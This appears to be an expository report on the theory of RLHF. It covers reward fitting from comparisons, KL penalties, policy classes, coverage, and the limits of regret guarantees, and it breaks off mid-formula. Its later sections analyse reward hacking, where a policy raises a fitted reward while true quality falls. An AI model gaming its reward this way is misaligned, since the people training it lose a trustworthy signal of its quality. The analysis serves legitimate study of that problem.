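# Theoretical analyses of RLHF: what their assumptions about policies, rewards and KL penalties rule out

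## What do theorists assume when they treat RLHF as reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it where they cannot write down a formula for success. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a funny joke, for example, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the method in 2017, when they used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Companies then applied it to large language models, most visibly to ChatGPT in 2022. Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, but the most likely continuation of a question is often not a good answer, and RLHF is a common way to fix this.

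Researchers have tried to prove how many comparisons RLHF needs to learn what people want, how fast the model improves, and what goes wrong when the measure of quality is slightly wrong. To do this, they have to simplify the real system, which has billions of parameters and many annotators. Most of the simplifications come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and reward. Whether a theorem applies to a real language model depends largely on which simplifications its proof uses.

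### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Theorists treat the language model as a policy, which gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(·|x) over responses y. RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, which theorists call the reference policy, π_ref.

In the first step, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among the answers of 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to each pair of prompt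 x and response y.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y to y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A reward advantage of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and an advantage of 2 wins 88%. Given n comparisons, where y⁺ beat y⁻ on prompt x, developers choose the r that makes the observed choices most probable. That is the r that maximises the sum, over all n comparisons, of

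log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Only differences between rewards enter this sum, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of r. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. This ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant raises every policy's score by the same amount.

The assumption about people is more questionable. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. Bradley-Terry would then require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such cycles may well occur in real feedback. For this reason, some theorists have dropped the reward function and look for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy. Bradley-Terry also gives all annotators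 a single r. If half of them strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, short and long answers get equal fitted rewards, which matches no annotator's preferences.

In the second step, developers train the policy to earn high reward without straying too far from π_ref. The standard objective is

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where x comes from the training prompts and y from π. The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π moves weight onto responses to which π_ref gives little probability. The penalty weight β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. If π may be any distribution at all, the best choice is the tilted policy, proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β); write π* for the tilted policy under the true reward. In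 practice developers work towards a high J_β by policy gradient, adjusting the model's parameters in the direction that raises the objective, with algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. An alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly.

In RLHF, "reward" can mean either the reward r* that supposedly governs the annotators' choices or the fitted reward that training maximises. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call r* the "oracular" reward in *RLHF Deciphered*. Developers want the policy to improve under r*, but Chaudhari and colleagues observe that they can only check whether it improved under the fitted reward. Some theorists simplify the problem by skipping the fitting step. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) let the learning algorithm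 query r* itself, with some noise, and remark that their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

Theorists assume both that r* exists and that it is bounded. Foster and colleagues put rewards in the interval [0, R_max], while *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts them between −1 and 1. These conventions are equivalent, since adding 1 turns the second into the first with R_max = 2. If the same rewards generate the comparisons, though, having a bound limits how strong a preference can be. With R_max = 1, no response can beat another more than 73% of the time, and no finite bound allows a response that every annotator is certain to prefer.

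Theorists also usually assume that the reward stays fixed while the policy trains. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this assumption often fails in RLHF, because developers update the reward model during training. Such updates are common in robotics and games, but less so in the fine-tuning of language models.

### One action or a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning theorists can model how a policy writes a response in two ways. The simpler model is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one action (the entire response), collects one reward, and moves on to an unrelated prompt. The other is a Markov decision process, in which the learner takes a series of actions and each one changes the state. In this model, each action is a single token (a word or a piece of one), the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward arrives after the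 last token.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation as a decision process in which the next state is the current text with the chosen token appended. The transitions are therefore deterministic and known in advance, whereas a robot that pushes a cup has to learn where the cup goes. For that reason, Foster and colleagues note, the problem is statistically equivalent whether each token or the whole response is treated as an action. The objective is also the same, because by the chain rule of probability the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A single penalty on the response therefore equals the sum of the penalties on its tokens.

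So the choice of description doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change what an algorithm can exploit. In the token-level description, an algorithm can return to a promising half-finished response and try another continuation, and Foster and colleagues build a method on this. The bandit description removes any need to explore the environment's dynamics. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, this is its main appeal and makes simpler methods such as DPO possible. Its drawback is coarse feedback, since a single score for an essay doesn't show which sentence earned it. In control problems, theorists usually assume that the total reward is a sum of rewards for single steps, so the fitted reward model can credit a good move wherever it occurs.

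Chaudhari and colleagues consider only a single exchange between user and model. If a user replies partway through, or the model calls a search engine and reads the results, the next state depends on something outside the model, and the transitions are no longer known. Foster and colleagues extend their token-level method to more general decision processes, but only where the algorithm can return to earlier states at will, which is possible with a text file but not in a conversation with a customer.

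### Four kinds of policy

A theorist also has to specify the class of policies that training optimizes over. With a vocabulary V of |V| tokens and every response padded to H tokens, there are |V|^H possible responses. Four such classes recur in the literature.

A tabular policy has a separate parameter θ(x, y) for every prompt and response:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ(x, y′)), with the sum over all responses y′.

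A sequence-level linear softmax policy starts from π_ref and reweights whole responses. Each pair (x, y) has a fixed vector φ(x, y) of d features, and the policy has d parameters:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β).

A token-level linear softmax policy does its reweighting one token at a time. Write y_h for the token at position h and s_h for the state there, meaning the prompt and all earlier tokens. With parameters θ_h and features φ_h for each position,

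π_θ(y_h | s_h) ∝ π_ref(y_h | s_h) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(s_h, y_h)⟩ / β).

This corresponds to a neural language model in which developers have frozen every layer but the last.

A general autoregressive policy is what developers actually deploy. A network f_θ, whose parameters serve all prompts and positions, reads the state and computes a score (a logit) for each possible next token v:

π_θ(y|x) = ∏ exp f_θ(s_h, y_h) / Σ exp f_θ(s_h, v), with the product over positions h and the sum over tokens v.

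Razin and colleagues require only that f_θ be differentiable in its parameters, which covers any ordinary neural network.

The two linear classes have similar formulas but differ in their normalizing sums, which are omitted by the ∝ notation. To turn weights into probabilities, the sequence-level policy needs a sum over all |V|^H responses. For the token-level policy, the sum at each position is over only |V| tokens, which a computer can do.

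Policy classes can differ greatly in their number of parameters. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, prompts of 3 tokens and responses of 5, there are 1,000 possible prompts and 100,000 possible responses, so a tabular policy has 100 million parameters, one for each prompt-response pair. A token-level linear softmax policy with 16 features per position has 80 parameters, 16 for each of the 5 response positions.

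At realistic sizes, a tabular policy needs far more parameters than a language model has. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a single prompt has more than 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A tabular policy needs a parameter for each one. LLaMA 7B has about 7 billion parameters for all prompts together, and retraining only its last layer, which maps 4,096 features to 32,000 logits, would adjust about 131 million of them.

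The main problem with a tabular policy is that it cannot generalise. After training on a million prompts, it responds to a new one exactly as π_ref would. Its size matters less, since nobody has to store it to prove theorems about it. In a network with shared parameters, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the answers to other prompts. These changes can help or hurt, and they account for much of RLHF's success or failure. Theorists still use tabular policies because the alternatives are hard to analyse. Razin and colleagues point out that the RLHF objective is non-concave even for tabular policies, and that guarantees of efficient training have been difficult to obtain.

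### Is the target in the class, and can the base model reach it?

Realizability is the assumption that the class being searched contains the target, which is r* for a class of reward models and π* for a policy class Π. Foster and colleagues assume the policy version. If the reward is linear, with r*(x, y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩, then π* is the member of the sequence-level linear class with θ = θ*, so the assumption holds as long as the allowed parameters include θ*.

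A tabular policy satisfies realizability automatically, because its parameters can produce any distribution that gives every response some probability. A tabular theorem may therefore depend on realizability without listing it as an assumption, but nothing guarantees it for a network of fixed size. Kaufmann and colleagues report that almost all the theoretical work they reviewed assumes both that rewards are bounded and that the model class contains the truth.

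Coverage concerns the starting model. Foster and colleagues measure it with the coefficient

C_cov(π*) = sup π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over all prompts x and responses y,

the largest factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the probability of any response. If π* writes a certain correct proof half the time and π_ref writes it once in 10,000 tries, C_cov is at least 5,000. Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses one must draw from π_ref before a high reward turns up by chance.

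With rewards in [0, R_max], tilting cannot raise any probability by a factor of more than exp(R_max/β), so C_cov is always finite, but it can still be too large to be useful. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the ceiling is about 22,000, and halving β raises it to about 485 million. The coefficient is also a worst case over every prompt, including prompts that no user would type. It can also grow exponentially with length, since Foster and colleagues show that a policy that at most doubles the probability of each token can still have a C_cov of 2^H or more.

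Chaudhari and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the fraction of all possible prompts, and of all possible responses to them, that annotators have judged. These fractions are tiny for any dataset, and they blame this, together with the way reward models extrapolate, for wrong scores on unfamiliar text. The diagnosis is plausible, but the fractions probably overstate the problem because they count every string equally, and nearly all strings are gibberish that neither annotators nor a sensible policy will ever produce. However, a policy trained hard against a flawed reward can produce strange text.

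### Which results carry over from one class to another

Razin and colleagues treat a tabular policy as a special case of an autoregressive one, even though the tabular policy assigns a logit to each whole response and the autoregressive one assigns logits to tokens. Given tabular parameters θ(x, y), the logit of a next token v can be defined as the logarithm of the sum of exp(θ(x, y)) over all responses y that begin with the text so far followed by v. The softmax of these logits gives the probability of v as the next token under the tabular policy, and the product of these probabilities over positions is π_θ(y|x). Both descriptions have the same parameters, so they have the same gradients, and training takes the same path.

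A single tabular instance can refute a claim about all autoregressive policies. If a theorem says that policy gradient always comes near the optimum within some number of steps, one tabular instance in which training takes longer disproves it, provided the instance meets the theorem's side conditions, such as a limit on how sharply the logits respond to the parameters. But a proof that training is fast for tabular policies doesn't establish the same for networks, because the proof may rely on each response having its own parameter, which networks don't have.

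The results of Razin and colleagues illustrate both cases. They prove that training any autoregressive policy, including a tabular one, is slow when the reward model barely separates the responses that the initial policy is likely to give. They also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that improves a tabular policy more slowly than an inaccurate reward model does. This construction refutes the claim that a more accurate reward model always trains a policy faster, but it does not establish that the effect occurs in a transformer on ordinary prompts. Razin and colleagues tested that in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the results agreed with the theory. The experiments were also needed because the proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates its gradients from sampled responses.

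The linear classes fit into the same scheme, with some qualifications. A token-level linear softmax policy is autoregressive, with log π_ref plus the linear term as its logit, so a hard instance in that class has the same implications as a tabular one. A tabular policy also fits inside the sequence-level linear class if each prompt-response pair has its own indicator feature, but then d is the number of pairs, and a bound that grows with d becomes useless. Foster and colleagues prove that some sequence-level policies have no token-level counterpart built from the same features, so a guarantee for sequence-level policies has to be proved afresh for token-level ones. They describe their lower bounds as relevant beyond linear softmax policies, but their algorithms as specialised to those policies.

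### What the surveys examine and what they take for granted

Liu and colleagues treat RLHF as a statistical problem. They cover disagreement among annotators, the choice of which comparisons to request, uncertainty about the fitted rewards, and reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high fitted reward without a matching gain in true quality. They examine the Bradley-Terry model in detail, including an extension that multiplies the reward difference by a reliability factor for each annotator, and ask whose preferences to estimate. They say much less about the policy. They maximise over π without restriction, and they discuss what a model can represent mainly when they remark that DPO is most attractive if the policy's parameterization can capture the preferences. They do not separate tabular from autoregressive policies, or ask what a bound on rewards contributes to a proof.

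*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari et al., 2025), a survey, focuses on the reward model. It criticises the use of a single deterministic reward, feedback that arrives only at the end of a response, and the scores that reward models give to text unlike their training data. In making these criticisms, it assumes that the reward model has enough capacity to fit every training example perfectly. This is a fair way to isolate the problem of generalisation, but it leaves open what happens when the reward model cannot fit even its training data.

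The most useful inventory is in the 2023 version of the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, which tabulates algorithms alongside the assumptions behind their guarantees, such as tabular decision processes, linear rewards and known transitions. For one method that learns linear rewards from a fixed dataset, the error bound contains the factor exp(2H·R_max), where H is the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as the permitted rewards grow. Nearly all the entries also assume bounded rewards and realizability, but the survey covers these two conventions in a single sentence before the tables. Apart from a remark that estimated rewards can become infinite, it then moves on to the results. Much of this theory also concerns general decision processes with unknown dynamics, a difficulty that single-turn text does not have. The updated journal version, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues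 (2025), covers control and robotics most fully and adds a dedicated section on language models.

The table below lists the assumptions, with a place where each one appears and the situation it excludes.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Situation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar reward with Bradley-Terry choices | The standard first step of RLHF, as Liu and colleagues present it | Preference cycles; groups of annotators who want different things |
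| Rewards in a bounded interval | Almost all the theory that Kaufmann and colleagues review | Responses that every annotator is certain to prefer; reward scores with no ceiling |
| A reward that stays fixed during training | Standard reinforcement learning algorithms | Developers who retrain the reward model as the policy changes |
| A single turn with known, deterministic transitions | The decision process of Chaudhari and colleagues | Users who reply midway; tools that return unpredictable results |
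| A KL penalty with fixed β > 0 | The objective of Foster and colleagues | Training with no penalty, or with one that developers adjust along the way |
| Tabular policy | The comparisons between reward models by Razin and colleagues | Any effect of training on one prompt upon the answers to another |
| Linear softmax policy | The algorithms of Foster and colleagues | Training that changes the model's internal features |
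| Policy realizability | The guarantees of Foster and colleagues | A model that cannot represent the tilted policy |
| Small C_cov | The runtime guarantees of Foster and colleagues | Good responses that the base model almost never produces |
| Exact gradients and infinitely small steps | The training-time results of Razin and colleagues | Noise from sampled responses; large updates |

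## When does an accurate reward model guarantee a good policy?

If the fitted reward r̂ is within ε of the true reward r* on every prompt and response, the trained policy falls short of the best policy under r* by at most 2ε. This is because switching from r̂ to r* lowers the score of the policy that is best under r̂ by at most ε and raises any other policy's score by at most ε. The bound holds for any policy class, with or without a KL penalty, provided that training finds the optimum under r̂. Razin and colleagues showed that an accurate reward model does not ensure that training finds it quickly.

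Developers cannot check a reward model on every response. At best, they can measure its average error on responses like those that annotators compared. Training then moves the policy towards other responses, where the reward model may be less accurate, and the resulting shortfall in true reward is called regret. To prove that a low average error implies low regret, a theorist has to make an assumption that extends the model's accuracy from the compared responses to the rest.

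### Learning a linear reward from comparisons

Analyses usually assume that the reward is linear. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that r*(x, y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ is a vector of d known features and θ* is an unknown parameter vector of bounded length. In a language model, φ would be the output of the last hidden layer, which they hold fixed. They assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and they estimate θ* with θ̂, the parameter vector that makes the annotators' n choices most probable.

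How close θ̂ comes to θ* depends on the direction. If every compared pair has the same value of some feature, the comparisons say nothing about that feature's weight. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the error with the covariance matrix of the compared differences,

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ zᵢᵀ, where zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′),

and the norm ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀ Σ v). For v = θ̂ − θ*, this is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the compared pairs, so it ignores any direction that the data never touched. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

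‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where C is a constant. (If the comparisons miss some directions, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and a matching term to the bound.)

The assumption of bounded rewards affects the guarantee through γ, the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that can occur. With rewards in [0, R_max], that slope is 1 / (2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max)), which is about 0.2 for R_max = 1 and about 0.00005 for R_max = 10. Since the bound depends on γ²n, the second case needs about 19 million times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. It needs more because when one response nearly always beats another, the votes give very little information about the size of the reward difference.

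So the estimate converges on the data. But Zhu and colleagues prove that this isn't enough for a good policy, using an example with one prompt and four responses. Here θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and annotators compare y₁ with y₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons and y₂ with y₃ in the other.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if y₂ beats y₃ (large n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
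| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The many comparisons of y₁ with y₂ determine the second weight, because the two responses differ only in the second feature. Only one comparison, between y₂ and y₃, gives information about the first weight. With probability 27% the annotator picks y₂ over the better y₃, and maximum likelihood then makes the first weight as large as the length limit of 2 allows. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, now picks y₁ and loses one point compared with y₄. More comparisons of y₁ with y₂ don't help, because they give no information about the first weight, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is. Yet the error in the Σ norm goes to zero as n grows, because the one bad comparison makes up a vanishing share of the data.

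### Pessimism

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is pessimism. Instead of trusting θ̂, the learner keeps every θ that lies within the error bound around θ̂, and scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of these θ gives it. For a linear reward this has a closed form,

score(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ̄(π) − v⟩ − w · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ̄(π) − v)‖,

where φ̄(π) is the policy's average feature vector, w is the error bound, and v is any fixed reference vector. (Comparisons reveal only differences, so subtracting v changes no ranking of the policies under θ̂, but a good choice of v can shrink the penalty.) A policy whose features point in a poorly covered direction pays a large penalty.

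With v = 0 in the example, y₃ scores 0 because its features are all zero. If the true θ* is among the plausible parameters, y₁ can't score above its true reward of −0.9, and y₂ can't score above −1, so the pessimistic learner avoids both. It picks y₃ at first, then y₄ once there is enough data to show that its reward is above zero. Annotators never saw y₄, but its features are the difference between those of y₁ and y₂, so comparing those two is enough to estimate its reward.

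The general guarantee follows the same steps. With high probability the chosen policy's true value is at least its score, its score is at least that of the best policy, and the best policy's score is below its true value by at most twice its own penalty. The regret is therefore at most

C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ̄(best) − v)‖.

The last factor measures only how well the data cover the best policy. The data need not cover bad responses, because the learner avoids responses whose value it can't estimate. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor.

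Nobody can compute this score exactly for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the original policy plays a similar role, and that their analysis gives a rationale for this penalty.

The resemblance is loose, though, because a KL penalty grows with distance from π_ref whether or not the data cover the new responses. In the four-response example, suppose π_ref is uniform and β = 1. If the only vote is wrong, the tilted policy still raises the combined probability of the two bad responses from 50% to about 80%.

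### From preferences to rewards

Zhu's learner works with a fixed dataset. If annotators are available during training, a learner can query them about exactly the responses whose rewards are still uncertain. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use such queries to turn any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm into one that learns from preferences.

The interface sits between the algorithm and the annotators and keeps a set of candidate reward functions. When the algorithm queries the reward of a response, the interface checks whether the candidates give roughly the same value for the difference between that reward and the reward of a fixed baseline response. If they do, it returns that difference without using annotators. Otherwise, annotators compare the response with the baseline many times, and the interface converts the response's share of wins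 into a reward difference and discards the candidates that don't fit.

Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that tolerates small reward errors then needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards. The number of votes it needs grows with the square of d_R/(α · g), up to logarithmic factors, where g is the reward error the algorithm tolerates and α is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward differences to choice probabilities. The eluder dimension, d_R, is roughly how many times a learner can mispredict rewards before it has identified the reward function. For linear rewards, d_R is about the number of features. For a tabular reward, it is about the number of prompt-response pairs, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful for text.

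The reduction also needs realizability and a known link function with a slope above zero. Wang and colleagues show why with an example in which annotators always prefer the first of three outcomes to the second, and the second to the third. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these preferences, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the first and third outcomes is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so no number of comparisons between the outcomes can show whether the gamble is better than the second outcome.

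The same problem arises with noisy choices when the curve that maps reward gaps to choice probabilities is unknown. Suppose the first outcome beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80%, and the first beats the third 90.3%. The logistic curve fits these probabilities with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, while another curve fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of the first outcome and a 39% chance of the third is slightly worse than the second outcome under the logistic curve and slightly better under the other. (The paper swaps these two probabilities, which makes the gamble worse under both curves.) The choice of curve matters for RLHF with a KL penalty because the tilted policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps, whereas a policy that always gives the top-ranked response depends only on the ranking.

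If people's preferences don't come from a reward function, an accurate reward model is no longer a meaningful goal. Wang and colleagues aim instead for the von Neumann winner, a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists, though it may have to choose among responses at random. In the 60-to-40 cycle from the previous section, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Wang and colleagues find it by having two copies of a learner play against each other, each earning a reward when annotators prefer its output. If a Bradley-Terry reward does exist and transitions are deterministic, as they are in text, the von Neumann winner is the policy that maximises that reward.

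The von Neumann winner doesn't require preferences to be transitive, but it depends only on how many annotators prefer each answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. If 51% of annotators slightly prefer short answers and 49% strongly prefer long ones, the von Neumann winner always writes short answers.

### Two ways to weaken the assumptions

Zhu and colleagues' error bound for linear rewards goes to zero as data accumulate. Their bound for nonlinear rewards has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as its parameters change, and this term remains however much data there is. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the term by comparing the fitted and true parameters through the reward's gradients instead of fixed features, and shows that the error then goes to zero with more data.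 The paper also avoids the usual limit on the complexity of the reward class.

In exchange, the theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient version of Σ to be above zero, so the comparisons must reveal something about every direction in parameter space. Each comparison covers only one direction, so a reward model with 7 billion trainable parameters would need at least 7 billion comparisons. The true parameters must also lie in the region searched. For nonlinear rewards, that region must be small, and its maximum size shrinks as the curvature and the number of parameters grow. The theorem therefore applies more to fine-tuning a small model near the true parameters than to large reward models in general.

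The smallest eigenvalue is more useful for choosing which comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a reward model of 84 parameters. After 100 comparisons, the model predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised accuracy to 77%, whereas adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%.

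*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) weakens the coverage assumption instead. Li and colleagues keep the linear reward and use the sequence-level linear softmax policy with a KL penalty. Earlier work of this kind often required the training data to cover all d feature dimensions, but they require only that the part of any response's features outside the covered subspace shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. A policy at a stationary point of the training objective then has regret of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

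But n here is the number of prompts, and Li and colleagues assume that the learner sees true rewards. They show that a policy trained on some prompts does well on others, but they don't address whether a reward fitted to comparisons is good enough. They describe the bound as free of the dimension d, and d doesn't appear explicitly in the formula, but the constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance. With features of bounded length, that inverse grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions the data cover. Their guarantee for stochastic gradient ascent also requires about n⁴ steps to match the 1/√n rate, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts.

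### Small average error, large regret

Without a structure such as linearity, a low average error in the reward model guarantees very little. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They take a bad policy whose behaviour is rare in the training data and a fitted reward that equals the true reward except on that behaviour, where it is very high. The average error is tiny because the data seldom include the behaviour, but the bad policy is optimal under the fitted reward.

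For a single prompt, suppose one terrible response has a true reward of 0 and every other response has 0.9. The terrible response makes up a millionth of the data, and the reward model gives it 1 but scores the others correctly. The reward model's average error is only one millionth, but the greedy policy always chooses the terrible response, for a regret of 0.9. Better data can't rule this out in general, because if a prompt has more than 1,000 terrible responses, any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability below 0.001.

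Fluri and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed data distribution that covers every possible input, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. Suppose there is one prompt and every response has probability at least m in the data. Then an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/m on any single response, so regret is at most 2ε/m. This bound is of no practical use for text, because with 10^450 possible responses m can be no larger than 10^(−450).

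Linearity blocks the construction because a linear reward that is wrong about the terrible response must also be wrong about every response with similar features. If annotators have compared some of those responses, fitting the reward to their comparisons corrects the error. In the four-response example, the error remained because only one comparison had tested the direction it lay in.

The construction still works under regularisation, but it needs a larger reward error. Suppose π_ref writes the terrible response once in a million times and β = 0.1. A fitted reward of 1 for that response, against 0.9 for the rest, now raises its probability only to about 2.7 in a million. For the tilted policy to write it half the time, its fitted reward must be about 2.3, which makes the average error only about 2.3 in a million. In general, a response of small probability p needs a reward advantage of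 β · log(1/p) to be written half the time, so the average error, roughly p · β · log(1/p), still goes to zero as the response gets rarer. Fluri and colleagues also find that the mismatch between error and regret persists under the KL penalty of RLHF.

This example needs a fitted reward above the true maximum of 1. If developers clip the fitted reward to [0, 1] and set β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million response stays below about 2.2%. A bad response that π_ref writes once in 10,000 times could still make up most of the policy's output. Clipping and the KL penalty together protect against sufficiently rare mistakes. Without clipping, heavy-tailed reward errors that produce enormous fitted rewards remove that protection.

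### When can raising the fitted reward never hurt?

Instead of low regret, a developer might want a guarantee that the true reward never falls when training raises the fitted reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same way.

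Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A proxy reward gives 1 to A and 0 to both B and C. Suppose first that the policy set contains only the three deterministic policies, each of which always gives the same response. The proxy ties B with C but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so the two rewards are unhackable even though they aren't equivalent.

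The same two rewards become hackable when every stochastic policy is allowed. Always writing B has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0, while writing A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has a value of 0.4 under both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A proxy that ranks the individual responses correctly can still be hackable. For example, a proxy that assigns 1, 0.9 and 0 to A, B and C has the right order, but it gives always writing B a higher value (0.9) than a mix of 70% A and 30% C (0.7). Under the true reward, the mix has the higher value, 0.7 to 0.5.

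Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy set contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on it only if they are equivalent. An open set here is a region in which the policy's probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. (In the abstract, they write that one of the two rewards must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent case.) The result holds because expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other, and that change is always possible inside an open set.

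Excluding bad policies doesn't change this. The set of policies within some ε > 0 of the best proxy value still contains an open set, as do the set of nearly deterministic policies and the set of tabular policies within a fixed KL divergence of a π_ref that gives every response some probability. For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently, but that partner need not be the reward model that a developer has fitted.

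If a policy set is infinite but contains no open set, the true rewards and a proxy may or may not be hackable on it. One such set consists of always-A and all mixtures of B and C. The first proxy above gives always-A 1 and every mixture 0, so it never reverses the true order. If the set instead consists of always-B and all mixtures of A and C, it includes the two policies that the true rewards and this proxy ranked in opposite orders, so the two reward functions are hackable.

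A language model belongs to this last group. A tabular policy class contains an open set, but a network with 7 billion parameters can't independently vary all of the more than 10^450 response probabilities. Its parameters are real numbers in theory, so its policy set isn't finite either. On a computer the weights take finitely many values, so the finite theorem applies, but it guarantees only that some unhackable partner exists. Skalse and colleagues say that their account of infinite policy sets is incomplete, and none of the other works discussed here settles the question.

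Language models are still likely to behave like the open case. If the gradients of the expected fitted reward and the expected true reward are both non-zero and point in different directions at some parameter setting, then some small change of parameters raises the fitted reward and lowers the true one. The gradients can easily point the same way everywhere when there is only one parameter, as along a line of mixtures, but with billions of parameters this would be very unlikely unless the two rewards rank the model's possible policies in nearly the same way.

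However, hackability in this sense requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". According to that paper, a better definition would specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how low the true reward must fall before the outcome counts as hacking.

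Another option is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its learned reward is unhackable relative to two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. This means that if the optimal policy beats the reference on the learned reward, it is no worse on the true reward. The guarantee covers the start and end of a training run that reaches the optimum, but not the policies in between, one of which a developer would get by stopping early.

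## What does the KL penalty add to the theory?

So far this report has treated the KL penalty mainly as a partial safeguard against errors in the reward model. The penalty also makes RLHF easier to analyse. With it, there is exactly one best policy, that policy can be written as a formula, and a small error in the reward does much less harm than it would otherwise. But these results concern the penalised objective J_β, and a policy can come close to the best possible J_β without giving people much better answers.

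### The identity behind the results

Take a single prompt and a reward r. The tilted policy is

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

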